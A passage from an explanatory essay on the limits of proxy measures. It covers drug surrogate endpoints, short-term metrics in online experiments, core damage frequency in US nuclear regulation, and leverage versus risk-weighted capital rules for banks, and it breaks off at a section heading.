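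People can also apply evidence against a surrogate too broadly. The first CAST report said it was unknown whether its results applied to other kinds of patients. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a 2026 review, argues that doctors have since extended them to many heart conditions the trial never studied, and so avoid flecainide in people it might help. The warning is well supported for people who have had a heart attack, but there is little direct evidence either way for people with these other conditions.

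Under the accelerated approval pathway, created in 1992 during the AIDS epidemic, the FDA can approve a drug because of its effect on an unvalidated surrogate that is "reasonably likely" to predict benefit. The company must then run a trial to confirm the benefit. The FDA accepts pathological complete response in breast cancer as such a surrogate. This is a sensible compromise if the confirmatory trial happens and somebody acts on the result. The process worked, though late, for bevacizumab, which lost its breast cancer approval after further studies found no effect on survival.

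The pathway has worked less well elsewhere. In 2021 the FDA used it to approve aducanumab for Alzheimer's disease because the drug cleared amyloid plaques from the brain, although several large trials had already shown that clearing amyloid did not reliably slow mental decline. Three of the agency's advisers resigned. MDedge's *Follow-Up Outcomes Data Often Missing for FDA Drug Approvals* reports that the manufacturer eventually withdrew the drug, citing disappointing sales. The Institute for Progress notes that when later trials of a cancer drug fail to show that patients live longer, the drug usually stays on the market and insurers keep paying for it.

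## Short-term metrics in online experiments

Drug researchers often have only a handful of trials to check a surrogate against. A large technology company can have hundreds, because it tests most product changes in randomised experiments, usually called A/B tests. It shows the new version to some randomly chosen users and the old version to others, then launches the change if the new version does better.

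Companies need proxies because the outcome they want is hard to detect in any one experiment. Zito, Greaves and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Pareto Optimal Proxy Metrics*, drawing on their work on a large recommendation system. A company's target outcome, or north star metric, might be long-term retention, profit, or the number of daily users. A typical experiment runs for one or two weeks on a small share of traffic, and a single change often moves the north star so little that random differences between users hide the effect. The early effect can also differ from the lasting one, for example when people click on a feature because it is new. Zito and colleagues advise teams to try larger or longer experiments before building a proxy, but a team that waits longer for each result tests fewer ideas.

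### The surrogate index

One solution is to predict the slow outcome from several fast ones. The economist Susan Athey and her co-authors introduced the surrogate index for this purpose, and *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (Chen, 2026) explains it. Suppose a retailer emails some of its customers and wants to know how the email affects whether they buy anything within two weeks. Website visits and items added to the cart show up within a day or two. The retailer fits a model on customers whose two weeks are already over, predicting purchases from these early signals and from what it knew about each customer beforehand. It then applies the model to everyone in the experiment and estimates the email's effect as the average prediction for the emailed customers minus the average for the others.

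Let Y be the outcome, T the treatment, S the early signals and X the customer's background. The index needs

E[Y | T, S, X] = E[Y | S, X].

Among customers with the same signals and background, average purchases must not depend on whether they got the email. This condition is closely related to Prentice's criterion for medical surrogates, and it fails in the same way when the signals miss an effect of the email on purchases.

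Chen calculates the error for a simple linear case. Suppose the email raises the early signal by 0.3 and each unit of signal raises the outcome by 0.5, so the email adds 0.15 through the signal. It also adds 0.0375 directly, perhaps because it reminds people of a shop they then visit in person. The true effect is 0.1875, and the index misses 0.0373 of it, nearly all of the direct part. The index includes a little of the direct effect because the prediction model leaves out who got the email, so some of that effect is attributed to the signal. If the direct effect were −0.20 instead, the email would lower the outcome overall, but the index would still show a gain of about 0.15.

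The assumption can fail even without a direct effect. Suppose visits rise one for one with a customer's keenness, spending equals visits plus keenness, and the email adds one visit for everybody. An emailed customer with five visits would have made four without the email, so she is less keen than a customer who made five unprompted, and she will spend less. A model trained on customers who got no email predicts two more units of spending for each extra visit when the true value is one, so it doubles the email's effect.

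If the retailer has to decide before any outcomes from the current experiment have arrived, it can't check the assumption in its own data. It has to use a prediction model fitted to an earlier group of customers and assume that the relationship between the short-term metrics and the outcome has not changed.

### Choosing a proxy from past experiments

*Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues, 2023) assumes that a company's past experiments and its next one are draws from the same population of product changes. It makes no claim about how a proxy causes the outcome. Medical statisticians take much the same approach when they estimate trial-level association, but they have far fewer trials.

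Let N be the true effect of a change on the north star, P its true effect on the proxy, and P̂ the effect on the proxy that the experiment actually measures. The team will base its decision on P̂, so Tripuraneni and colleagues define proxy quality as the correlation, across experiments, between P̂ and N:

quality = corr(N, P̂) = corr(N, P) / √(1 + noise / spread)

Spread is the variance of P across experiments, and noise is the variance of the random error in P̂ within an experiment. The random error is independent of N, so it doesn't change the covariance between the proxy and the north star. But it raises the variance of the measured effects from spread to spread plus noise, which is where the square root comes from. The numerator increases with agreement between the proxy and the north star, and the denominator increases with noise. Noise is inversely proportional to the number of users,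 so it has less effect in larger experiments.

Suppose a hypothetical streaming service can choose between two metrics as a proxy for long-term retention. Return visits in the second week have a true correlation of 0.8 with retention, but in an experiment with a million users, their noise is eight times their spread. Clicks have a true correlation of only 0.4, but their noise is a quarter of their spread.

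| Users in the experiment | Quality of return visits | Quality of clicks | Return visits have the right sign | Clicks have the right sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.27 | 0.36 | 59% | 62% |
| 10 million | 0.60 | 0.40 | 70% | 63% |
| 100 million | 0.77 | 0.40 | 78% | 63% |

Clicks are the better proxy at a million users, although they are only half as well aligned with the north star as return visits. Return visits become the better proxy at about 2.3 million users. Clicks hardly improve beyond that point because their main limitation is weak alignment rather than noise. The last two columns follow from another result in the paper. If the effects are normally distributed around zero, the measured proxy effect and the true north star effect have the same sign with probability ½ + arcsin(quality)/π.

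To use the formula, a company has to know how the true effects vary, and it only ever sees measured ones. It also measures the proxy and the north star on the same users. If chance puts a few more enthusiasts in the treated group, both clicks and retention go up there, so the measured effects are correlated even when the true effects are not. Tripuraneni and colleagues deal with this by fitting a hierarchical model, which has two levels. At the upper level, each experiment's true effects come from a common distribution. At the lower level, the measured effects equal the true ones plus noise. The covariance of the measured effects is then the sum of two parts:

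covariance of measured effects = covariance of true effects + covariance of noise

The company can estimate the noise part from the variation among users within each experiment, and the model uses that estimate to infer the true part. The paper illustrates this with simulated data in which the true effects have a correlation of 0.2, while the noise has a correlation of 0.7 and twice the variance. The raw measurements would have a correlation of about 0.53.

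The same method can combine several metrics into one weighted proxy. The calculation is identical to one that investors use to get the most return for a given amount of risk. The method avoids putting large weights on two metrics that largely duplicate each other, just as an investor gains little from holding two shares that always move together.

Tripuraneni and colleagues tested the method on 307 experiments from a recommendation system, using three metrics that experts had picked. They fitted the weights on three quarters of the experiments at a time and tested them on the rest. The combined proxy reached a quality of 0.302, compared with 0.279 for an earlier way of combining the metrics and 0.258 for the best single metric. These values are modest, since under the normal model a proxy with a quality of 0.302 has the right sign about 60 percent of the time, though many of the errors would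 involve effects close to zero.

Like the regressions across past drug trials, this approach accounts for effects of past changes that the risk model omits, but it does not protect against a new kind of change. If a team has spent years adjusting the order of recommendations and then adds advertisements to the feed, the old experiments provide little evidence of how clicks and retention will move together. Tripuraneni and colleagues concede that their assumption of one stable population is strong and does not suit every application.

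### Pareto-optimal proxies and holdback groups

The quality formula merges agreement and noise into one number, but Zito and colleagues measure them separately. They measure a metric's sensitivity as the share of past experiments in which it showed a statistically significant change, and its directionality as its correlation with the long-term north star. Across 70 metrics and more than 300 experiments, the more sensitive metrics tended to be less correlated with the north star. The least sensitive metric was the north star's own short-term value, which was also the best correlated with its long-term value.

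A weighted combination of metrics is Pareto optimal if no other combination improves either sensitivity or correlation without worsening the other. To find such combinations, Zito and colleagues divide the range of sensitivity into narrow bands and search each band for the combination with the highest correlation. The team then uses its knowledge of the product to choose among the results.

Across more than 500 later experiments over six months, a proxy for daily active users built in this way was 8.5 times as sensitive as the short-term north star. When the long-term north star moved significantly, the proxy did too 72 percent of the time, compared with about 40 percent for the short-term north star. The proxy never moved significantly in the opposite direction in these experiments, and in other analyses it did so in fewer than 1 percent of experiments. This is good evidence about changes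 with large effects. It is weaker evidence about the many changes whose effect on the north star was too small to detect, although the north star still moved in the proxy's direction on average. "Long-term" here meant the last seven days of a thirty-day experiment, which is itself a proxy for whether people are still using the product a year later.

The company refits the proxy every five to six months because the relationship between the proxy and the north star metric can drift. Zito and colleagues also recommend a cumulative long-term holdback, which they call the best tool they have found for validating a proxy. The company withholds all the changes it launched based on the proxy from one group of users, and compares that group's north star metric with everyone else's.

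A holdback can detect the combined effect of fifty launches whose individual effects are too small to measure in single experiments. It also tests the launches that the proxy selected, which are the ones most likely to have had lucky noise or an unusual side effect. Like the death count in CAST, it detects harm from causes nobody has thought of. However, it takes months, doesn't identify which launch did the damage, and can only find harm after the company has exposed most of its users to it.

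### Omitted effects too small to detect

Chen also compared the surrogate index with six other methods in eleven kinds of simulated experiment, several of which broke the methods' assumptions on purpose. In most of them, only some of the users' outcomes had arrived by the time of the decision. The main rival to the index was PPI++, a form of prediction-powered inference, which uses the same predictions but corrects them against the outcomes that have arrived:

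estimate = effect among users with known outcomes + λ × (predicted effect among all users − predicted effect among users with known outcomes)

The weight λ depends on how good the predictions are. If the users with known outcomes are a random sample, a systematic error in the predictions appears in both terms inside the brackets and cancels on average. An omitted effect therefore makes PPI++ less precise without biasing it.

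When the surrogacy assumption held and between 5 and 20 percent of outcomes were known, the index cut the typical error by a factor of 2.9 to 5.5 compared with using the known outcomes alone. PPI++ cut it by a factor of 1.3 to 1.5. Chen found that the natural test of whether the index is safe to use, checking if the two methods disagree by more than chance would explain, misses a range of harmful violations. With 10,000 users and a fifth of outcomes known, a direct effect making up between 9 and 37 percent of the total effect made the index's confidence intervals unreliable but went undetected in most datasets. With 100,000 users the range was 3 to 16 percent, because a larger experiment detects smaller violations but also has narrower intervals, which smaller violations can make unreliable.

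Real data gave similar results. In an email marketing experiment on 64,000 customers, Chen hid most purchases at random to simulate the delay. The index was off by 24.9 percent, and its 95 percent intervals contained the true effect only 7.2 percent of the time. The test raised an alarm in 11 percent of runs.

Chen recommends PPI++ as the main analysis and the index as a secondary check. But PPI++ needs a random sample of outcomes that includes enough events. When purchases were rare in a sample of 30,000 users from an advertising dataset, its 95 percent intervals contained the true value only 85 percent of the time. A team can't use PPI++ until some outcomes have arrived.

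### Ranking proxies against a noisy north star

A company with a large archive of experiments can still have too little information about its north star metric to choose a proxy well. Provenzano (2026), in *The Noise Is the Signal*, studied 69 candidate proxies across 262 experiments on a consumer platform, with a median of 2.25 million customers in each arm. The north star was profit during the experiment and the four weeks after it. Its reliability, the share of the variation between experiments that reflects true effects rather than noise, was 0.104. The uncertainty interval included zero, so the measured differences in profit could have been all noise. The median candidate proxy had a reliability of 0.759.

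The measured north star had a reliability of 0.104, so even a perfect, noiseless proxy would have a correlation of only about 0.32 with it. A few experiments with extreme results also dominated the comparison, so for the typical candidate proxy, the 262 experiments carried about as much information as ten equally influential ones.

Provenzano asked whether removing the shared noise, as Tripuraneni and colleagues do, leads to a better choice of proxy under these conditions. The correction makes the estimate of each candidate's alignment less biased, but in this archive it made the ranking of candidates worse, and a company needs the right ranking to choose a proxy. Suppose candidate A's true covariance with the north star is 1.0 and B's is 0.8, while the noise adds 1.0 to A and 0.4 to B. The raw figures are 2.0 and 1.2, so A correctly leads by 0.8. Subtracting the noise covariance exactly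 reduces that lead to 0.2. The uncertainty from having few experiments is as large as before, so the company would need sixteen times as many experiments to rank A and B as reliably.

The example works because the better proxy also shares more noise with the north star. This shared noise mostly reflects how strongly the two metrics correlate across customers. To test whether the shared noise was informative, Provenzano split each experiment's customers into random halves and measured the proxy on one half and the north star on the other, so that their errors were independent. Candidate proxies that shared more noise with profit also tended to agree with it better across the halves, with a rank correlation of 0.65.

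In simulations built to resemble the archive, ranking candidates by raw correlation put 82 percent of pairs in the right order. A mild correction, which adjusted for noise in the proxy but not for the shared noise, raised this to 85 percent. A correction that removed all the shared noise lowered it to 64 percent, not far above the 50 percent expected from guessing. Provenzano did not run Tripuraneni and colleagues' full model, but a closely related one found about a third of the five best candidates, compared with two thirds for the raw correlation. On real experiments held back for testing, the methods ranked in nearly the order the simulations predicted, though no individual difference between them was statistically significant.

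Customer-level correlations are not generally enough to validate a proxy, just as patient-level correlations were not enough to validate tumour response in breast cancer. Clickbait is the usual online example. People who click more may also buy more, yet a misleading headline can raise clicks and lower purchases. Most of Provenzano's candidates were combinations of the same 14 metrics, and among those 14 alone the association with shared noise was weaker (0.50) and could have been due to chance. The result also depends on the archive. In the simulations, one of the full corrections began to outperform the raw correlation at 262 experiments when the north star's reliability was 0.60, but when reliability was 0.10 it still performed worse with 1,000.

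Provenzano also found that an unreliable outcome can make a proxy look better than it is. When the same customers supplied both the proxy reading used to decide on a launch and the profit reading used to evaluate it, the raw correlation's score on held-out experiments rose from 0.249 to 0.562. A company can easily avoid this by using different customers for the two readings.

### Proxies that Meta adopted and rejected

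Darmon, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *proxymate*, describe how Meta vets its proxies in practice. Of the six uses they report, four ended with a proxy that passed, in one case after an adjustment, and two with the rejection of every candidate. (They altered the published figures for confidentiality and say that the relative sizes and the conclusions still hold.)

One successful proxy comes from Meta, where a measure of unpaid bills takes more than 60 days to mature. A machine-learning model predicts the final figure immediately. Its predictions for individual units were poor, but across 27 comparisons from 22 past experiments, the predicted treatment effects accounted for 82 percent of the variation in the actual effects and had the right direction in 23 comparisons. When a comparison was left out of the fit, the prediction of its effect size was too inaccurate to rely on, which Darmon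 and colleagues attribute to noise in the 60-day outcome. Meta therefore uses the proxy to decide whether a change helps or hurts, in about 300 experiments a year, and waits for the mature figure when it needs a precise effect size.

The company rejected all three candidate metrics for how common scams are on a messaging platform. The team checked them against expert reviews, mostly of accounts from a queue of flagged content. The first candidate agreed well with the experts on those accounts. After the team reweighted the sample to resemble the whole platform, the three candidates caught only 17, 32 and 30 percent of scam accounts, and the experts' estimate of how common scams were fell from 31.9 to 3.0 percent.

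Prediction-powered inference would not have corrected the first candidate. Without the reweighting, it gave 10.7 percent, because it adjusts a proxy towards the reviewed sample, which was unrepresentative. The 3.0 percent is also uncertain, because a few ordinary accounts carried very large weights. More reviews from the same queue would add little information about the accounts that nobody flags, so a better check would require experts to review accounts drawn from the whole platform.

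## Core damage frequency in nuclear regulation

A technology company can wait a few months and compare its proxy with the real outcome, but a nuclear regulator can't, because its job is to prevent that outcome. Suppose each reactor in a fleet of a hundred, roughly the size of the American one, has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an accident that severely damages its core. The fleet would have about one such accident a century, and the chance of thirty years without one would be 74 percent. That chance would be 97 percent if the reactors were ten times safer, and 5 percent if they were ten times more dangerous. A clean record can therefore rule out a very dangerous fleet but can hardly distinguish an acceptable fleet from an excellent one, so the US regulator, the NRC, has to rely mostly on calculation.

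The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) aims to limit the added risk of death for people who live near a plant. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a presidential commission's recommendations led the NRC to state its safety philosophy explicitly, and in 1986 it adopted two quantitative health objectives. A neighbour's risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1 percent of the risk from all other accidents. The risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1 percent of the fatal cancer risk from all other causes. *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (White, 2024) traces the history of these objectives for the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a group that promotes advanced reactors.

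The cancer objective allows about 2 extra deaths a year per million people, which is too few to detect by counting deaths. White's figures for 2022 show a gap of about 620 per million between the cancer death rates of Utah and Mississippi. The NRC therefore uses two surrogates that are easier to calculate. Core damage frequency, the surrogate for cancer risk, is how often analysts expect severe damage to the fuel in a reactor. Large early release frequency, the surrogate for prompt deaths, is how often they expect a large amount of radioactive material to escape before people nearby can evacuate.

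### From deaths to core damage

To turn a limit on deaths into a limit on accidents, NRC staff divide the risk they will allow by the chance that the accident kills a given neighbour:

highest acceptable frequency = allowed annual risk of death / chance of death if the accident happens

They took the chances of death from a detailed risk assessment of a single plant, Surry in Virginia.

| Step | Prompt death | Fatal cancer |
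|---|---|---|
| Background risk per year | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 2 × 10⁻³ |
| Allowed risk (0.1 percent of that) | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Chance of death in a worst-case release | 3 × 10⁻² | 4 × 10⁻³ |
| Highest acceptable frequency per year | 1.67 × 10⁻⁵ | 5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Goal after rounding down | 1 × 10⁻⁵ (large early release) | 1 × 10⁻⁴ (core damage) |

Some of the margin comes from the last row, where the staff rounded down to the next power of ten. This rounding leaves a factor of 1.67 for prompt deaths and a factor of 5 for cancer. Neither factor is based on an estimate of what the risk model omits.

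The assumptions behind both calculations add further margin. The cancer calculation assumes that every damaged core leads to a failure of the containment, the strong building around the reactor, and then to a large release. The prompt-death calculation assumes that every large early release has a 3 percent chance of killing a given neighbour. In the Surry assessment, the frequency-weighted average chance was about 1.1 percent for the seven releases that contributed most to the risk.

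The Surry assessment was Level 3. Level 1 stops at core damage and Level 2 at the release of radioactive material, while Level 3 continues to the resulting deaths, so the Surry results offer a partial test of the two proxies. White's tables imply that a neighbour's annual risk of prompt death was about 1.6 in 100 million, roughly a thirtieth of the allowed risk. The cancer risk was less than a thousandth of its limit. The release that the staff used to derive the core damage goal accounted for less than 0.2 percent of the cancer risk.

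White calls the derivation extremely conservative, and that seems right for the accidents in the model. But the study compares the proxies with a calculated outcome, and both omit any accident missing from the model. The factor of thirty is perhaps more useful as a measure of room for error, since omitted accidents would have to add about thirty times the prompt-death risk of all the modelled ones before Surry reached the limit.

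The health objectives also depend on background death rates, which change. Accidental deaths in the United States rose from 5 to 6.8 per 10,000 people between 2016 and 2022, largely because of drug overdoses. If the NRC updated its baseline mechanically, it would allow reactors to impose 36 percent more risk of prompt death. White doubts that overdoses belong in the baseline.

White also argues that a cancer baseline of 1.5 to 2 deaths per 1,000 people is conservative because it covers all population groups. This seems backwards, since a higher baseline allows more risk. At the NRC's figure of 2 per 1,000, the allowed risk exceeds 0.1 percent of the cancer death rate for every group in White's table, including people in Mississippi, whose rate of 1.78 is the highest. The margins elsewhere are large enough that this hardly matters for safety.

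### What a risk assessment includes

Analysts begin a probabilistic risk assessment with a list of initiating events, such as a loss of power from the grid. For each event they draw a tree that branches wherever a safety system could work or fail. They calculate the probability of each failure from data on pumps, valves and operators' mistakes. Core damage frequency is the total frequency of the paths that end in a damaged core.

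Suppose a plant loses grid power once in twenty years. It has two backup diesel generators that each fail one time in fifty, and its crew fails to restore power in time in one case out of ten. If these failures are independent, the frequency of this path is

0.05 × 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 2 × 10⁻⁶ per year,

which is fifty times below the goal. Now suppose that once in 2,000 years a flood drowns both generators and the electrical equipment around them, and that core damage always follows. The flood adds 5 × 10⁻⁴ per year, which is 250 times the calculated figure and five times the goal.

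Something like this happened at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in March 2011. An earthquake cut the plant off from the grid, a tsunami flooded most of its backup generators, and three reactors melted down.

Three cores melted in the same accident, which exposes a weakness in a metric that treats each reactor separately. If two reactors on one site each have a core damage frequency of 5 × 10⁻⁵ per year and their accidents have unrelated causes, we should expect one damaged core on the site every 10,000 years on average, and almost never two at once. If all of the risk instead comes from floods that damage both cores, we should expect two damaged cores at once every 20,000 years on average. The metric is the same in both cases, but a crew with two melting cores is less likely to prevent a large release from either.

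The risks from reactors at the same site also add up, and some sites have several (Fukushima Daiichi had six). Under the assumptions of the NRC's derivation, a reactor exactly at the large early release goal uses 60 percent of the allowed risk of prompt death. If the objectives apply to the site as a whole, two such reactors would exceed that limit, and five reactors at the core damage goal would use all of the allowed cancer risk.

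The accident also caused harm that the derivation leaves out, because both health objectives cover only deaths. Nobody is known to have died of acute radiation exposure, but more than 100,000 people had to leave their homes. White acknowledges that a reactor accident can contaminate the surrounding area for decades and disrupt the lives of hundreds of thousands of people. Large early release frequency also excludes, by definition, a large release that occurs after nearby residents have evacuated.

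Other omissions result from where analysts set the boundary of the assessment. Core damage means damage to fuel in the reactor, so even a severe accident in a plant's spent fuel pool doesn't count toward the core damage frequency. An assessment of full-power operation leaves out accidents during shutdown, when the fuel still gives off heat and crews may have taken safety equipment apart for maintenance. A 2007 NRC feasibility study on licensing future plants left fuel handling and storage for a later stage. Separate security rules mostly cover deliberate attacks. In its March 2026 replies to public comments, the NRC confirmed that owners need not design new plants to withstand attacks by enemies of the United States.

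### The NRC's procedure for omitted effects

The NRC has a procedure for handling known omissions from a risk assessment, and *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017) divides it into stages. For example, a plant's owner might want permission to keep a backup generator out of service for longer repairs when the plant's risk assessment doesn't cover floods.

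The plant's owner first identifies the risk results that the decision depends on. In some applications, these are the plant's core damage frequency and the increase that the change would cause. The owner then lists the hazards, operating states and level of detail that the assessment needs for this decision, and compares the list with its existing assessment, which does not cover floods.

The plant's owner then screens each gap, checking whether it is too small to matter. A qualitative argument may be enough, for instance that the plant stands far above any river or sea. Otherwise the owner can calculate an upper bound, most simply by assuming that every flood high enough to pass the plant's flood wall damages the core. If such a flood comes once in ten million years, it adds at most 10⁻⁷ per year to the core damage frequency, a thousandth of the goal, and the owner can leave it out. If it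 comes once in 50,000 years, the bound is 2 × 10⁻⁵ per year, a fifth of the goal, which is too large to dismiss.

An owner who can't screen out the floods can build a flood model. It is cheaper to change the request so that it depends less on the missing part, perhaps by doing the repairs only in the dry season. The owner could also add compensating measures, such as a temporary generator on higher ground, and monitor the equipment to check whether the analysis was too optimistic. NRC staff then review the omissions separately from doubts about the model's parameters and form.

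Bounding is a good method because the analyst needs only an upper limit on the omitted effect. But in the flood example, that limit depends on the frequency of very rare floods, which may be the least certain number in the analysis. Small omissions can also add up. If an owner drops fifty hazards that could each contribute 1 percent of the goal, together they could contribute half of it.

The NRC relies on defence in depth to protect against hazards that nobody has listed. Part 53, its new set of rules for reactors, defines the term. According to the copy of the rules published by Lexaris, a design needs at least two independent and redundant layers of defence, and its owner must not rely exclusively on any single one, "no matter how robust". A policy statement from 1995 encouraged wider use of risk assessment, but as a complement to the NRC's existing engineering rules and in support of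 defence in depth. A low core damage frequency therefore helps justify approving a plant but is not sufficient alone.

A third figure that White lists shows how this kind of backstop can protect against omissions that nobody has identified. If a core is damaged, the chance that the containment fails should be below 0.1. A designer might calculate a core damage frequency of 10⁻⁷ and propose to save money by building no containment. Even if every damaged core caused a large early release, the calculated release frequency would be a hundredth of the goal, but the design would fail the containment test. If the designer has missed something and the true core damage frequency is 10⁻⁴, the plant without containment has a release frequency ten times the goal, while a plant with a containment that works nine times out of ten just meets it.

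Layers protect against unknown failures only if the failures don't affect every layer. Fukushima Daiichi had several backup generators, but the tsunami reached most of them. Defence in depth also has no clear rule for how many layers are enough, so it can become expensive. A developer whose calculations show very low risk will naturally object to paying for another layer.

### Reactors for which core damage means less

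Developers of new reactor types also object to the goals themselves. The Surry calculation is for a large water-cooled reactor with a thermal power of 2,441 megawatts. White contrasts it with a 5-megawatt microreactor, which would hold far less radioactive material. Some designs use coated fuel particles that trap radioactive material even during an accident. In a molten salt reactor that dissolves its fuel in the coolant, the fuel is liquid in normal operation, so a melted core can't indicate an accident.

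If the danger to neighbours falls in proportion to power, the chance that an accident at the microreactor gives one of them a fatal cancer drops from 4 × 10⁻³ to about 8 × 10⁻⁶. Dividing the allowed risk by this, as before, gives a core damage frequency of about 0.24 per year, so the reactor could damage its core about once every four years and still meet the cancer objective. The existing goal is about 2,400 times stricter, which supports White's view that it fits such designs badly. Still, few people would want to license such a reactor. Frequent core damage would be good evidence that the designers had misunderstood the reactor, which would also make their estimate of the danger to neighbours less trustworthy.

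NRC staff proposed to avoid the problem by regulating the target outcome directly. Their drafts of Part 53, begun in 2020, would have made the two health objectives a licensing requirement, whereas the agency had previously used them only to inform its decisions. White objects that an applicant could hardly show compliance without a detailed probabilistic risk assessment, so the requirement would rule out simpler methods that might suit some designs better.

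All four commissioners rejected the requirement, for somewhat different reasons. Annie Caputo wanted to keep using the health objectives to gauge safety but leave them out of the rule. David Wright preferred to let applicants propose a metric, which could be the health objectives, core damage frequency or something new. Bradley Crowell pointed out that the older rules did not need a limit on total risk because they contain detailed engineering requirements that together make the safety case. The chair, Christopher Hanson, thought making the health objectives the only measure could be needlessly inflexible. In March 2024 the commissioners told the staff to require a "comprehensive plant risk metric" as one part of a larger set of requirements. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025) supported that limited role in its comments on the proposed rule and said the new metric should not be the only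 measure of safety.

### Part 53 in 2026

The NRC's final rule for advanced reactors took effect on 29 April 2026, according to a copy of *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Advanced Reactors* (2026). Developers can use either this rule or the older licensing rules. Its key provision, *Safety criteria for licensing-basis events other than design-basis accidents* (eCFR), requires applicants to present "comprehensive risk metrics" that meet objectives acceptable to the NRC and provide an appropriate level of safety. The provision sets no numerical value for these metrics. It also requires measures for defence in depth.

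Applicants can use a probabilistic risk assessment, another systematic evaluation of risk, or a combination, and must keep it up to date (eCFR). *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), by the law firm K&L Gates, says the NRC expects the assessment to cover external hazards, how multiple reactor modules affect one another, and risks from unfamiliar fuels and coolants. This adds some traditionally omitted risks to the calculation, although analysts will have little operating experience from which to estimate the new risks.

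The Breakthrough Institute's *Part 53* criticises the rule because it doesn't clearly define "safe enough" and the new metrics have no clear baseline. The institute thinks this gives applicants some flexibility but also creates uncertainty for them. Another commenter asked the NRC to define "adequate protection", the legal standard for a licence. The NRC refused, saying that its older regulations don't define the term either and that meeting the full set of requirements is enough.

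That answer is reasonable for the older rules, which fix many features of a plant in detail, but weaker for Part 53, where the applicant proposes both the metric and the target. A developer has an incentive to choose a metric that makes its own design look good, such as one that leaves out the design's worst weakness. NRC staff can refuse a bad proposal, but only if they recognise what it omits. In August 2026 they published a draft guide describing approaches they would accept, *Comprehensive Risk Metrics and Associated Risk Performance Objectives for Commercial Nuclear Plants*, and took comments until 21 September.

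The rule may soon change again. On 1 July 2026 the NRC proposed a revision of its reactor regulations, including Part 53, under a presidential order to overhaul them. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* quotes the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, as saying that the revision would "strip out rigid frameworks and unnecessary conservatism". He hoped the commission could review a final version around the end of the year or early in 2027. Some of the old requirements may well be wasteful, but a margin kept for effects that the risk model omits will always look unnecessary to someone who judges it by that model.

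In October 2026 the NRC finalised a separate change that lets developers support commercial applications with data from reactors they have demonstrated for the Department of Energy or the military. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data* reports that the sceptics included the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group that has long criticised nuclear regulators. Critics feared that the change would weaken independent oversight and lower safety standards, and pointed out that the demonstration programmes may use different risk thresholds and containment practices from commercial plants.

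The NRC replied that it would still review every application independently, and it added a passage to the rule confirming that safety standards stay the same. Critics may doubt whether it has the staff to do these reviews well. At a congressional hearing in May, Crowell said the agency had lost its "most experienced folks", and the White House has proposed cutting nearly 200 more full-time employees.

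The critics' point about differences resembles the problem of trusting a surrogate endpoint for a new type of drug. A demonstration reactor can run safely for years at a site with no serious flood risk, but this is poor evidence that the same design would be safe beside a river. According to ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data*, applicants must identify differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety. This should reveal the difference in flood risk, but not a difference that neither the applicant nor the NRC has thought to look for.

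## Leverage ratios and risk weights in bank regulation

Bank regulators try to prevent failures that cost depositors or taxpayers money, or that spread to other banks. Large banks fail more often than reactors melt down, so regulators can check their proxies against real failures, though most of these happen in crises that may be decades apart. The main proxy is capital, which is what a bank owns minus what it owes. A bank with £1,000 million of assets and £960 million of debts to depositors and other lenders has £40 million of capital, so it can lose up to £40 million and still be able to repay everyone.

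A regulator can judge whether £40 million of capital is enough by dividing it by the bank's total assets. The result is the leverage ratio, here 4 percent. In this calculation, a government bond counts the same as an equally large loan to a struggling company. Alternatively, the regulator can multiply each asset by a weight that reflects its risk, and compare capital with the weighted total.

International rules have relied mainly on risk weights. *The dog and the frisbee* (Haldane and Madouros, 2012), a Bank of England speech, describes how complicated the weights became. The first agreement, Basel I in 1988, was 30 pages long and used five weights between 0 and 100 percent, so a bank could work out its capital ratio with pen and paper. Basel II, in 2004, was 347 pages long and let banks use their own models to calculate how much capital their loans required. By 2012 a large bank might need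 several million calculations. Basel III, agreed in 2010, added a minimum leverage ratio of 3 percent.

### One balance sheet under both rules

Suppose the bank holds three kinds of assets. The modelled weights below are invented, but low weights were fairly common. Aikman, Galesic and colleagues (2014) report in *Taking uncertainty seriously* that some banks' mortgage weights had fallen to 5 percent.

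| Asset | Amount (£m) | Basel I weight | Weighted amount (£m) | Modelled weight | Weighted amount (£m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government bonds | 300 | 0% | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| Mortgages | 500 | 50% | 250 | 15% | 75 |
| Company loans | 200 | 100% | 200 | 60% | 120 |
| **Total** | 1,000 | | 450 | | 195 |

If the bank needs capital worth 8 percent of its weighted assets, the requirement is £36 million with the Basel I weights and £15.6 million with the modelled ones. A 3 percent leverage ratio requires £30 million in either case.

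A bank that cut its capital to £15.6 million would become insolvent if its assets lost 2 percent of their value. Such a loss is extremely unlikely if the model is right. With £30 million, the bank would survive the loss even if the model is wrong. But the leverage requirement would still be £30 million if the bank swapped all its government bonds for company loans, whereas the Basel I requirement would rise from £36 million to £60 million.

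### What the risk models left out before 2008

Under Basel II, a bank using its own model sorts borrowers into grades and estimates the chance that a borrower in each grade will default within a year. A formula then sets capital high enough that losses should exceed it only once in 1,000 years. Haldane and Madouros point out that a typical credit model used 20 to 30 years of data, barely one crisis cycle, and that a model of trading losses might use less than five.

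Short samples make the estimates uncertain, but the models also omitted some effects. The weights apply to what a bank owns, regardless of how it borrows. A bank that relies on short-term loans from other financial firms can therefore face the same capital requirement as one funded by stable household savings, although those firms are much more likely to withdraw their money in a panic. The weights also missed much of the danger that one bank's failure poses to others. The rules even required much less capital for lending within the financial system than for lending outside it.

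The weights also influenced what banks bought. The economist José De Gregorio, in a commentary also titled *The Dog and the Frisbee*, argues that banks moved into assets whose weights were too low, especially mortgages. Their total assets could then grow much faster than their weighted assets, so they became more indebted without the regulated ratio showing it, an instance of Goodhart's law.

### Which ratio predicted the failures

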